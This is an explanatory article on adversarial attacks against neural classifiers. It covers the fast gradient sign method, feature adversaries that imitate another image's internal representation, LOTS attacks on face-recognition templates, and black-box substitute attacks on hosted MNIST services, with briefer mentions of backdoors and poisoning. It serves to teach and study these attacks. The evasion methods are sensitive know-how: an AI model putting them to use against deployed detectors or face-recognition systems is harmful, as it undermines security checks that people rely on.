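# Attacks on deep representations, black-box attacks, and their influence on backdoor threat models

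## Representations, adversarial examples and what an attacker knows

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. An attacker may alter an input just before a model classifies it, or tamper with the data the model learns from. An attacker may also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Spam filters, malware scanners and face recognition systems are natural targets because someone benefits when they fail.

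In 2015, Sabour and colleagues showed that an imperceptible change to an image can make a network's internal activity match the activity produced by an unrelated image. In 2016, *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, by Papernot and colleagues, showed that an attacker who sees only the labels a remote classifier returns can still attack it by training a stand-in model and attacking that. Some later backdoor attacks also match internal activity, and some assume that the attacker never sees the victim. Whether they took these ideas from the two earlier papers or merely resemble them varies from case to case.

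### Layers and representations

A neural classifier turns a list of numbers into a label. For a digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, the list holds 784 pixel values between 0 and 1. The network passes them through a chain of layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds an offset, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing every negative result with zero. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, write the chain as nested functions, which for three layers gives

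φ(x) = φ₃(φ₂(φ₁(x)))

where x is the input and each φ on the right is one layer with its own weights. The numbers that come out of a layer are its activations. The final layer produces one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score.

A representation is the whole vector of activations that an input produces at a chosen layer. Many authors call it the input's features. In AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the next-to-last layer gives a representation of 4,096 numbers, which the last layer turns into scores for 1,000 classes. Engineers often keep the lower part of a trained network and attach a new final layer for another task. The part they keep is an encoder, meaning a network or part of one whose output other components use.

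Szegedy and colleagues searched for the images that most strongly activate a single unit in a layer, and then for those that most strongly activate a random mixture of units. Both searches returned groups of images with an evident common theme. The researchers took this as a sign that meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole, with no special role for individual units. Computer vision researchers had also come to treat the distance between two representations as a rough measure of how alike two images look. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out that this distance is a poor guide to what people see if a change too small to notice can move an image to a different class.

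### Measuring error and measuring change

A loss is a number that is low when the model favours the correct label and high when it doesn't. The loss L(θ, x, y) depends on the model's parameters θ (all its weights and offsets), the input x and the correct label y. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss. An attacker at test time holds θ fixed and calculates how the loss would change in response to a small change in each input value. These responses form the input gradient, ∇ₓL, which has one entry per pixel. Backpropagation, which computes gradients for training, computes this one just as efficiently.

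The attacker also needs to measure how much an input has changed. The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every pixel. The L∞ distance is the largest change in any single pixel. Carlini and Wagner use both in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), along with L0, which counts how many pixels changed.

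Which of two changes is bigger can depend on the measure. Shifting all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 gives an L∞ distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of 2.8. Turning one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 under both. Calling an attack "small" is therefore incomplete without naming the measure, and each of these measures only approximates what a person would notice.

### Adversarial examples

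An adversarial example is an input changed slightly at test time to make a model get it wrong. Researchers had built such inputs against the linear classifiers in spam filters by the mid-2000s, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks. In 2013, two groups independently developed the modern method, in which the attacker uses gradients to find the change.

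In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors that flag malicious PDF files by counting how often certain keywords occur in a file's structure. Deleting an object from a PDF tends to break the file, but adding one is easy, so they only allowed the counts to rise. Their attack repeatedly changes the counts in the direction that most reduces the detector's "malicious" score, and moves them back within a set distance of the original file's counts whenever they exceed it. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get past a linear support vector machine, which classifies a file using a weighted sum of its counts.

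In the same experiment, neural networks at first looked much harder to fool, because their score was nearly flat around many malicious files and the gradient was too small to guide the search. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the file towards known harmless ones, the search could progress and evasion became far more common. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust, which defenders had to keep relearning for years. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, describe a family of defences that relied on hiding gradients, and a later attack that defeated several of them.

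Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example". To attack an image classifier f, they looked for the smallest change r to an image x, measured by L2, such that f(x + r) equals a label of the attacker's choosing and every pixel stays in its valid range. Finding an exact solution is usually infeasible, so they approximated one by minimising a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for the chosen label, tuning the weight until the label flipped. This worked for every network they studied and every image they tried. For one small MNIST network, changes averaging 0.063 per pixel (as a root mean square) reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise averaging 1 per pixel made digits hardly readable but still left accuracy at 51 per cent. The direction of the change evidently matters far more than its size. The altered images also often fooled networks other than the one they were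 built for, a tendency now known as transferability.

### The fast gradient sign method, by hand

The search that Szegedy and colleagues used was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here sign(·) replaces each nonzero entry of the gradient with +1 or −1. Each corresponding pixel moves by exactly ε (epsilon), so the L∞ distance between x and x′ is ε.

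As a small example, suppose a classifier has three inputs, weights w = (2, −3, 1) and no offset, so its score is s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃. It assigns the label +1 when s is positive and −1 when s is negative. The input x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.5) has the true label +1 and a score of 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, so the classifier labels it correctly.

The logistic loss, L = ln(1 + e^(−ys)), is 0.554 here. Its input gradient is about −0.426 times w, or (−0.85, 1.28, −0.43). The method keeps only the signs, (−1, +1, −1). With ε = 0.1, the new input is (0.4, 0.5, 0.4), and its score is 0.8 − 1.5 + 0.4 = −0.3. The predicted label flips, and the loss rises to 0.854.

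The score fell by 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.6, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The method is exact for a linear model like this one, so no other change within the same L∞ limit could lower the score further. Adding 0.1 to all three inputs would be an equally large change by both L2 and L∞, but it would leave the score unchanged, because 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.

The effect grows with the number of inputs. If ε stays at 0.1 and the average absolute weight stays at 2, increasing the number of inputs to 784 raises the possible shift in the score from 0.6 to 156.8, even though no pixel changes by more than before. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples in deep networks also arise from many tiny changes that push the score in the same direction, because networks that are easy to train behave in a largely linear way.

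Their main evidence was that such a crude method works. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a maxout network (a kind of deep network) misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. A change of 0.25 is visible, but the digits are close to pure black and white and people still read them easily. On ordinary photographs ε can be much smaller. A value of 0.007 changed the label GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, gave to one picture, and a person could not see the difference.

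In a deep network, the gradient at x describes the loss only near x, so one long step can miss stronger perturbations. Projected gradient descent instead takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. If a step goes beyond the permitted distance from the original input, the attack moves back to the nearest permitted point. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran this attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, so the researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

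Adversarial training is a defence in which the developer generates adversarial examples against the current model at each stage of training and trains on them with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut their maxout network's error on fast gradient sign examples from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, whereas training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2 per cent. Vassilev and colleagues still count adversarial training among the three classes of defence that have proved resilient, though it requires extra computation and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs.

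### Threat models

Whether an attack works depends on what the attacker is allowed to know and do. A threat model specifies in advance the attacker's goal, what they know, and what they can change.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals into three broad categories: stopping a system from serving its users, making it produce wrong outputs, and extracting private information from it. Evasion and backdoor attacks aim for wrong outputs. An untargeted attack succeeds on any error, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label. Targeted attacks are harder when there are many classes, and this difference is easy to overlook when comparing success rates from different papers.

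Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and parameters and can compute input gradients directly. Other attackers can only send inputs and see the outputs. They use the model as an oracle, a term that *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) traces to cryptography. Some oracles return a confidence score for each class, so the attacker can estimate a gradient by changing an input slightly and measuring how the scores change. Others return only the predicted label, which stays the same until an input crosses into another class. An attacker with the least access gets no outputs from the model, so they build the attack on another model and rely on transferability.

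The term "black-box" covers every case in which the attacker doesn't know the model's internals, which is one reason to read claims about black-box attacks closely. Vassilev and colleagues use "gray-box" for cases in which the attacker has partial knowledge, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters.

Biggio and colleagues tried an intermediate case in 2013. Their attacker knew the detector's classifier type and which keywords it counted, but had neither its parameters nor its training data. The attacker collected 100 PDF files of the same general kind, used the detector to label them, trained a surrogate on those labels, and attacked the surrogate. The resulting files evaded the real detector only slightly less often than files built with full knowledge. Training a substitute on the victim's own labels therefore predates the 2016 paper that made it famous, although the 2013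 attacker started with much more information.

The last part of a threat model is what the attacker can alter. In the 2025 taxonomy, this may be the test inputs, the training data, the training source code, or the model's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues also list the ability to send queries as a capability, and they distinguish attackers who can insert training examples but cannot control the labels. Under that restriction, attackers make clean-label poisons, which are altered training examples whose labels look correct to a human inspector.

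| Attack | Goal | Knowledge | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | A wrong label for a particular input, either any error or a chosen one | Anything from full parameters to no access at all | Test inputs |
| Poisoning | Poor performance in general, or errors on a few chosen inputs | White-box, gray-box and black-box versions all exist | Training data, sometimes labels or parameters too |
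| Backdoor | Chosen behaviour whenever the trigger is present | Varies with the route, from a share of the training data to the whole model | Training data, training code or parameters, and later the test input |

The taxonomy classifies attacks that use adversarial examples as evasion. It classifies the usual backdoor as a form of poisoning, so the last two rows overlap. A backdoor differs from the other attacks because the attacker acts twice, first to plant the behaviour and again to put the trigger into a test input. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

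What an attacker can know about the model also depends on when they act. An adversarial example targets a trained network, whose gradients the attacker may or may not be able to see, whereas someone poisoning a training set must act before the final parameters exist and can at best predict them. Prediction is much easier when the victim plans to reuse a public encoder and train only a new final layer, because the attacker can then compute each poison's representation in advance.

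## Making one image's representation match another's

Anyone with a copy of an encoder can compute the representation of any image. It takes more work to make an image with a chosen representation, such as a picture that still looks like a car but has the representation of a dog. Sabour, Cao and colleagues described a general method for doing this in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, first posted in November 2015 and published at ICLR in 2016. They call the result a feature adversary. Attackers who tamper with training data later used much the same objective to build poisons.

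A similar method already existed for hand-designed representations. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) cites earlier work by Tatu and colleagues, who added adversarial noise to give any two images nearly identical representations in SIFT, an older way of describing image patches.

### The objective and the solver

The attack needs a trained network and two images. The attacker alters the source image, Is, and the guide image, Ig, supplies the representation to imitate. The attacker also chooses a layer k. If φk(I) is the representation of image I at that layer, the attack solves

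minimise ‖φk(I) − φk(Ig)‖₂² over all images I, subject to ‖I − Is‖∞ < δ

The first part is the squared L2 distance between two representations inside the network. The second part limits the L∞ distance between the original picture and the changed one. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so with δ = 10 every colour value must stay within 10 of its original.

Sabour and colleagues used δ = 10 for most layers, networks and images, and raised it only for layers close to the input. They acknowledged that there are better measures of human vision than L∞, but thought it improved on L2. By eye, they found the distortion negligible at δ = 10. It became visible at larger values, but even then they saw little or no trace of the guide.

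The gradient of the objective with respect to the pixels is 2Jᵀ(φk(I) − φk(Ig)), where J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each activation at layer k changes when each colour value changes. Each activation therefore contributes to the gradient in proportion to its difference from the guide's value. Backpropagation computes the product without building the table.

Sabour and colleagues passed this gradient to L-BFGS-B, a standard optimiser. L-BFGS uses the gradients from recent steps to estimate how the objective curves, which lets it choose better steps than it could from the current gradient alone. The final B stands for bounds, because this version gives every variable its own lower and upper limit, so it can enforce an L∞ limit directly. If a colour value in the source is 120 and δ is 10, the solver searches between 110 and 130. Caffenet, the AlexNet variant that the researchers studied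 most, takes 154,587 colour values as input, each with its own interval.

Szegedy and colleagues had also used gradients and a bounded form of L-BFGS, but they aimed at a wrong label. The feature attack requires a target image and a chosen layer instead of a target label, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. An enormous range of representations can lead to the same label, and Sabour and colleagues suggested that this might make it unsurprising that labels are easy to change. By contrast, matching a guide image at Caffenet's next-to-last layer, FC7, means bringing 4,096 numbers close to the guide's values.

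The objective contains no label, but the altered image usually gets the guide's label anyway. The layers after FC7 take only FC7's activations as input, so an image that closely matches the guide there gets nearly the same class scores. Sabour and colleagues tested this on 100 random source and guide pairs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with δ = 10. Caffenet assigned the guide's label to 95 per cent of the altered images and the source's label to none.

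The researchers repeated the test on AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG CNN-S, all trained on ImageNet. They also tested AlexNet trained on Places205, a dataset of scenes, and AlexNet trained on a mixture of scenes and ImageNet objects. These networks gave 97 to 100 per cent of the altered images the guide's label. Networks other than the one attacked misclassified an average of 54 per cent of the images, though usually not as the guide's class.

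### How close the match gets

Sabour and colleagues measured the match by dividing the distance to the guide's representation after the attack by the distance at the start. The ratio is d(α,g)/d(s,g), where s, g and α are the representations of the source, the guide and the altered image. It is 1 if the attack makes no progress and 0 if the match is perfect.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, with s = (2, 1) for the source image and g = (8, 9) for the guide. The differences are 6 and 8, so the starting distance is 10. If the attack produces an altered image with activations α = (8, 7.8), the remaining distance to the guide is 1.2, and the ratio of remaining to starting distance is 0.12. The altered image is about 9.1 from its source in this space, although the two pictures look the same to a person. Any ratio below 0.5 guarantees that the altered image is nearer to the guide than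 to the source.

For the trained Caffenet, the average ratios were as follows.

| Layer | Number of activations | δ = 5 | δ = 10 | δ = 15 | δ = 20 | δ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2, the second convolutional layer | 186,624 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Norm2, a normalisation layer just after it | 43,264 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| FC7, the next-to-last layer | 4,096 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

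At FC7, the attack removes 88 per cent of the distance with δ = 10, and larger changes remove little more. It is much less effective near the input, where almost half the distance remains even with δ = 25, which makes the distortion easier to see. An attacker who wants a close match without a visible change therefore has good reason to choose a late layer.

How close the attack gets at each layer doesn't track the number of activations it has to match. Norm2 has less than a quarter as many activations as Conv2, but their ratios are almost identical. The attack gets closer at the third convolutional layer than at Norm2, even though Norm2 has fewer activations.

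The FC7 result also held on a larger set of more than 20,000 pairs. Sabour and colleagues paired 20 source images, some from ImageNet and some from Wikipedia, with guides from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. With δ = 5, the attack brought the ratio below 0.8 for 99.9 per cent of pairs. With δ = 10, only 8 per cent of altered images were closer to their source than two images of the source's class typically are to each other. Caffenet already classified all the guides from ImageNet's training set correctly, so the experiment provides less evidence about imitating images that are hard for the network to classify.

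*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reports the same effect in standard networks. In its experiment, one randomly chosen image is optimised until its representation at the next-to-last layer nearly matches that of another. The optimised image usually looks almost unchanged. The paper argues that if a representation really encoded what a picture shows, two images could have similar representations only if they showed similar things.

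### Whether the altered image looks normal inside the network

A representation can be close to the guide's and still be unusual, because the remaining error could point in a direction in which natural photographs never vary. A defender could then look for this difference. Sabour and colleagues tested for it in several ways.

They first compared neighbours. For each altered image and its guide, they found the three training images with the closest representations, leaving the guide itself out of the altered image's list. If the two representations are interchangeable, the lists should agree. The results for 100 random pairs per network, with δ = 10 and at most 500 iterations of the solver, were:

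| Network and layer | All three neighbours shared | At least two shared |
|---|---|---|
| Caffenet, FC7 | 71% | 95% |
| AlexNet, FC7 | 72% | 97% |
| GoogLeNet, last pooling layer | 87% | 100% |
| VGG CNN-S, FC7 | 84% | 100% |
| AlexNet trained on Places205, FC7 | 91% | 100% |
| AlexNet trained on scenes and objects, FC7 | 85% | 100% |

They also ranked every image in a class by its average distance to its three nearest neighbours, which measures how crowded its part of the space is. The median difference in rank between an altered image and its guide was between about 1 and 6 percentiles, depending on the network, but the largest gap on Caffenet was about 65 percentiles.

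Another test modelled the space around the guide. The researchers took the guide's 20 nearest neighbours and fitted a probabilistic PCA model to 15 of them, chosen at random. PCA, or principal component analysis, finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The probabilistic version turns this into a Gaussian distribution that is wide in those directions and narrow in the rest. The researchers moved its centre onto the guide and scored each point z by

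ΔL(z, g) = L(z) − L(g)

where L is the log-likelihood under the model. The guide scores 0 and nothing can score higher. A point quite close to the guide can still score badly if it lies off in a narrow direction.

For comparison, they also scored the five near neighbours left out of the model and the guide's 41st to 50th nearest neighbours. The model fit the altered images well at both FC7 and Pool5, a pooling layer with 9,216 activations. The results were similar whether the guide came from the network's training set or from outside it, so the effect doesn't depend on the network having been trained on the guide. But the model is centred on the guide, so it gives higher scores to any point that an optimiser has pushed towards the guide. The test is therefore better at ruling out an obvious oddity than at proving that the representation is natural.

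The Gaussian model could also fit badly if the neighbours are sparse or lie on a strongly curved surface. Sabour and colleagues therefore added a measure that relies only on directions. For the same reference neighbours x₁ to xₙ, it is

Ω(z, g) = (1/n) Σᵢ ⟨xᵢ − z, xᵢ − g⟩ / (‖xᵢ − z‖ ‖xᵢ − g‖)

Each term is the cosine of the angle between the direction from z to a neighbour and the direction from the guide to the same neighbour. The average is 1 if every neighbour lies in the same direction from both. For example, suppose the guide is at (0, 0) in two dimensions and its neighbours are at (4, 0) and (0, 4). A nearby point at (1, 0) scores 0.985. A distant point at (−8, −8) scores only 0.83, because both neighbours lie in roughly the same direction from it. On this measure too, the altered images resembled ordinary points near the guide.

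The last test reconstructed images from their representations with a method from Mahendran and Vedaldi, which searches for an image whose activations match a given set and penalizes unnatural pixel patterns. When Sabour and colleagues applied it to the altered images, reconstructions from early layers looked more like the source, and those from late layers looked like the guide. When the attack targeted the third convolutional layer, reconstructions from that layer showed a mixture of the two.

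The reconstruction method searches for an image whose activations match those of the altered image. The altered image is itself a perfect match, yet the method returns something like the guide. The reconstruction therefore shows what kind of natural image would normally produce those activations, but it cannot recover what the network responded to in the altered image.

### How label-aimed examples differ

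Sabour and colleagues ran similar tests on label-aimed examples, which they built with the method of Szegedy and colleagues. A feature adversary and its nearest neighbour were in similarly crowded parts of the space, but the crowding ranks of a label-aimed example and its nearest neighbour showed little relation. The probabilistic PCA model also explained label-aimed examples poorly.

The two methods are not compared on quite equal terms. A label-aimed example has no guide, so the researchers centred the model on the example's nearest neighbour instead. The label method also looks for the smallest change that gives the wrong label, which tends to leave the result near the border between classes, where few ordinary images lie. Part of the contrast may therefore come from where each search stops.

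When Sabour and colleagues replaced L-BFGS-B with a single fast gradient step towards the guide's representation, the model fitted the results less well. To make an image look normal inside the network, the optimiser therefore has to get close to the target representation, not just move towards it.

They also examined which units were active. Many units in these networks output exactly zero for a given image. The researchers counted the units active for both the source and the altered image, and divided by the number active for at least one of them. If each image activates 100 units and they share 21, the overlap is 21/179, or about 12 per cent. The average overlaps with the source on Caffenet were:

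| Layer | Feature adversary | Label-aimed example |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 78% | 94% |
| Third convolutional layer | 60% | 85% |
| Fifth convolutional layer | 33% | 70% |
| FC7 | 12% | 39% |

In the convolutional layers, the proportion of active units hardly changed under either attack. Label-aimed examples kept far more of the source's active units than the feature attack did, even though the network mislabelled them. The feature attack must therefore have switched many units off and a similar number of others on. A defence that looks for representations unlike those of normal images has more evidence to use when the attacker aims at a label. Sabour and colleagues left open whether a model could learn to detect feature adversaries.

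### Where the method fails

On LeNet, a small classifier, Sabour and colleagues' method worked on only some images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a set of tiny colour photographs. For others, they had to raise δ until traces of the guide became visible. They did not report how often this happened, but suggested that network depth, the size of the region each unit responds to, or the kind of image might explain it.

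Papernot and McDaniel (2018) later gave figures for a related case in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*. Their classifier compares an input with training examples at every layer and gives a prediction low credibility if the labels of the closest examples don't support it. They tested it against an attacker who knows about the defence, using feature adversaries aimed at the first layer. They chose as the guide the image from another class whose first-layer representation was closest to the input's.

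The attack succeeded on 19.6 per cent of MNIST digits with a limit of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and on 70.0 per cent of images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, with a limit of 0.1. Both limits are much larger than Sabour's 10 out of 255, about 0.04 on the same scale. The successful images were either ambiguous to a person or had visibly turned into the wrong digit. Papernot and McDaniel attribute this to the choice of the first layer, which fits the weak results near the input of Caffenet. Their experiment can't separate the difficulty caused by the layer from the difficulty caused by the digits.

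Sabour and colleagues also attacked an ImageNet-trained Caffenet after fine-tuning it on Flickr Style, a collection of photographs sorted by visual style. The attack often failed at FC7, where the solver stopped before it got near the guide. It still worked easily at FC8, the layer of raw class scores, so the extra training had not made the network robust. Their explanation is that the training had distorted the general-purpose representation at FC7, so that L2 distance there no longer gave the solver a useful goal.

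### LOTS and arbitrary target representations

L-BFGS-B is slow, and the original method takes its target from a single guide image. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, removed both restrictions. LOTS stands for layerwise origin-target synthesis, and it accepts any vector t as the target for layer k. The vector can be the representation of one image, an average over many images, or something that no image has ever produced. The method follows the gradient

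η = ∇ᵢ ( ½ ‖t − φk(I)‖² )

where the subscript means that the gradient is taken with respect to the image I.

In the iterative version, each step divides the gradient by its largest absolute entry and subtracts the result from the image, so no colour value moves by more than 1 out of 255. The algorithm then clips any value outside the valid range to the nearest limit. It rounds a copy of the image to whole numbers and checks whether that copy imitates the target. The next step continues from the unrounded version, so very small changes can add up. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a software collection of attacks, describes an implementation of feature adversaries that is also iterative, with a chosen step size and number of steps.

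LOTS has no δ. It stops when the match is good enough or, in the experiments, after 500 steps. Rozsa and colleagues therefore had to measure the visible change afterwards. They used PASS, a score that *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (Rozsa, Rudd and Boult, 2016) introduced. PASS first aligns the altered image with the original, because people tend not to notice a slight shift or rotation, and then compares their structure. A score of 1 means the images are identical.

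The test case was face recognition, where a target representation is often more useful than a target label. Face recognition systems must recognise people who were not in the network's training data, so the network has no output class for them. Engineers therefore remove the last layer and average the representations of several photographs of a person into a template. A new photograph matches the person if its representation is close enough to the template.

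Rozsa and colleagues built two such systems from VGG Face, a public network trained on 2,622 people. One measured L2 distance and the other cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors. Both used FC7 representations and a threshold that would wrongly accept about 1 in 1,000 comparisons between different people. They also attacked the complete VGG Face classifier, including its last layer. They used one photograph each of 12 people, half of whom were not in the training data, and tried to make each photograph pass as each of the others.

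Against the complete classifier, LOTS succeeded in about 98.4 per cent of attempts when aimed at the output layer and 98.3 per cent when aimed at the FC7 templates. For each photograph, it failed on between 41 and 45 target people, mostly the same ones each time. Against both distance-based systems, it succeeded for every photograph and every target, and the changes were generally harder to see. For the six people outside the training data, average PASS scores ran from 0.989 to 0.996 on the cosine system, compared with 0.972 to 0.993 when the attack aimed at the classifier's output. The cosine system recognised faces more accurately than the other distance-based system but was also easier to attack.

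Rozsa and colleagues concluded that systems built on deep features are less robust than the complete network. But the two are not equally hard to fool, because an image must score higher for the target than for everyone else to fool the classifier, while it only has to cross a threshold to fool a distance-based system. A stricter threshold would make the distance-based system harder to fool. The researchers expected LOTS to work against stricter thresholds, but left open whether the changes to the image would still be hard to see.

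The attacker in these experiments also knew a great deal about the system. LOTS needs gradients from the encoder, which was public in this case, and the target was the system's own stored template. Rozsa and colleagues suggest that an attacker could make a similar template from photographs found online, but they did not test how well an image aimed at that substitute would match the stored template.

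## Training a substitute for a model that returns only labels

Feature adversaries and LOTS both need gradients from the network under attack, so the attacker must have a copy of it. A company that sells access to a classifier over the internet usually keeps the parameters private. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, posted in 2016 and published in 2017, described an attack that works without them. The attacker trains a substitute on the labels that the remote classifier returns, builds adversarial examples against the substitute, and relies on transferability to make them work on the remote classifier.

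### What the attacker knows

The remote classifier is the attacker's oracle. Internally it computes a probability Oⱼ(x) for every class j, but the attacker sees only

Õ(x) = the class j with the largest Oⱼ(x)

Papernot and colleagues restricted the attacker to labels because real attackers get labels more often than probabilities. This makes the attack harder, because a digit with a 51 per cent probability of being a 3 gets the same label as one with a 99 per cent probability, and the attacker can't tell which one is close to the border with another class.

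The attacker doesn't know the number or type of layers in the oracle. They also have neither its training data nor any other large labelled dataset. They know what sort of input the oracle accepts and what its labels mean, which is enough to choose a sensible type of substitute, such as a convolutional network for images. The attack is untargeted, and people must be able to recognise the altered input.

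Earlier attacks assumed that the attacker had more knowledge or data. Biggio and colleagues, for instance, studied an attacker who already knew part of the detector's design. Other researchers had trained substitutes on independently collected, labelled datasets, which are hard to assemble when the target model learned from tens of thousands of examples. In this attack, the target model supplies all the labels, and the attacker generates most of the inputs.

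### The algorithm

The attack trains the substitute in rounds.

1. The attacker collects a small seed set of typical inputs, for instance ten images of each digit.
2. They choose an architecture for the substitute.
3. They send the inputs to the oracle and record its labels.
4. They train the substitute on the labelled set.
5. They make new inputs from the existing ones, add them to the set, and return to step 3.

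Papernot and colleagues call the fifth step Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. It makes each new input with the formula

x′ = x + λ · sgn(J_F(x)[Õ(x)])

where F is the substitute and J_F(x) is its Jacobian, here with a row for every class's output and a column for every pixel. The attacker takes the row for the label that the oracle gave to x, keeps only the signs, and moves each pixel by λ (lambda), which was 0.1 in most of the experiments. The attacker already has the oracle's label for x and computes the rest on the substitute, so the only new query is the one that labels x′.

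The three-input classifier from the earlier fast gradient sign example can serve as a small substitute. Its score is 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃, and a positive score means the label +1. Suppose the oracle gives the label +1 to the input (0.5, 0.4, 0.5), which has a score of 0.3. The Jacobian row for +1 has the signs (+1, −1, +1), so a step of 0.1 produces the new input (0.6, 0.3, 0.6) and raises the score to 0.9. If the oracle returns −1 for this input, the substitute is wrong in that region, and the next round of training can correct it.

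With λ = −0.1, the step instead leads to (0.4, 0.5, 0.4), where the score is −0.3. This point is on the other side of the substitute's boundary, so the oracle's label for it helps show whether the oracle's boundary lies in the same place. Papernot and colleagues found that switching the sign of λ every few rounds made the substitute agree with the oracle more often. They explain that repeated steps eventually push pixels out of the valid range, where clipping cancels any further movement. In one test against a neural network, switching the sign raised agreement after nine rounds from 78 to 89 per cent.

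Querying the oracle at random doesn't work. Even if every pixel of a 784-pixel digit could only be black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, a number with 237 digits. When Papernot and colleagues chose their queries by adding Gaussian noise, the substitutes failed to learn. They suspect that noise doesn't represent the kind of input the oracle handles. The oracle will label an image of static, but that label gives little information about how it separates a 3 from an 8. Augmentation instead starts from recognisable digits and changes them in small steps, in directions that affect the substitute's output.

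### Counting the queries

Each round doubles the dataset, so n seeds grow to n · 2^ρ inputs after ρ rounds. With 100 seeds, six rounds require 6,400 queries and ten rounds require 102,400. That many queries is expensive on a paid service and may attract attention.

Papernot and colleagues reduced it with reservoir sampling, a method of drawing a fixed number of items from a list so that each has the same chance of selection. The set doubles normally for the first σ (sigma) rounds. After that, the attacker picks only κ (kappa) inputs in each round and makes new inputs from those. The total becomes n · 2^σ + κ · (ρ − σ). With σ = 3 and κ = 400, ten rounds cost

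100 · 2³ + 400 · (10 − 3) = 800 + 2,800 = 3,600 queries

which is about 96 per cent fewer than before. The substitute gets somewhat worse. In the test where sign switching had raised agreement to 89 per cent, adding reservoir sampling lowered it to 83 per cent, still above the original 78.

The saving was less worthwhile when the oracle was a decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no tests. Agreement fell from 63 per cent with the basic method to 49 per cent with both refinements. Decision trees were the hardest oracles to imitate in these experiments, possibly because their output changes abruptly between regions of the input space.

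### Attacks on hosted classifiers

The main target was a network hosted by MetaMind, an online service that trained neural networks for its users. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to their own account. After 36 hours the service gave them access to a classifier with 94.97 per cent accuracy, without revealing its architecture or training algorithm.

They trained one substitute from 150 digits in the MNIST test set and another from 100 digits they drew with a laptop trackpad. After six rounds the substitutes reached 81 and 67 per cent accuracy on MNIST, both low for such an easy dataset. They then used each substitute to alter 10,000 test digits with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3. MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24 per cent of the digits altered using the first substitute and 78.72 per cent of those altered using the second.

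A substitute can therefore be a bad classifier and still be useful to an attacker. The fast gradient sign method uses only the direction in which to change each pixel, and the substitute can get enough of those directions right while misclassifying many digits. Papernot and colleagues also found that the signs of the substitute's gradients were correlated with those of a digit oracle they had trained.

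They repeated the attack on digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using either a neural network or logistic regression as the substitute. Logistic regression is a linear model that turns weighted sums of the inputs into probabilities. Amazon's service also returned probabilities, but the researchers discarded them. The table gives the share of altered digits that each oracle misclassified at ε = 0.3.

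| Queries | Amazon, neural substitute | Amazon, logistic substitute | Google, neural substitute | Google, logistic substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |
| 2,000, with sign switching and reservoir sampling | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |

Amazon's documentation indicated that its classifier was a logistic regression, which may explain why a logistic substitute did so well with only 800 queries. The researchers could not find out what kind of model Google used.

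They also trained their own network to recognise 43 kinds of German traffic sign and attacked it using only the labels it returned. At ε = 0.3, the network misclassified between 64 and 69 per cent of the altered signs, depending on the substitute. A substitute that started from 500 images and reached 60 per cent accuracy worked about as well as two that started from 1,000 images and reached 71 per cent.

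### How much these results show

The hosted services were real, but the researchers had trained all three models themselves on a public dataset. They knew the task exactly, and most of their seeds came from the same collection as the training data. Using the hand-drawn digits as seeds instead lowered the attack's success rate by less than six percentage points, which is the best evidence that this overlap matters little. Nobody tested whether the attack would work as well on a commercial model with an unfamiliar training set.

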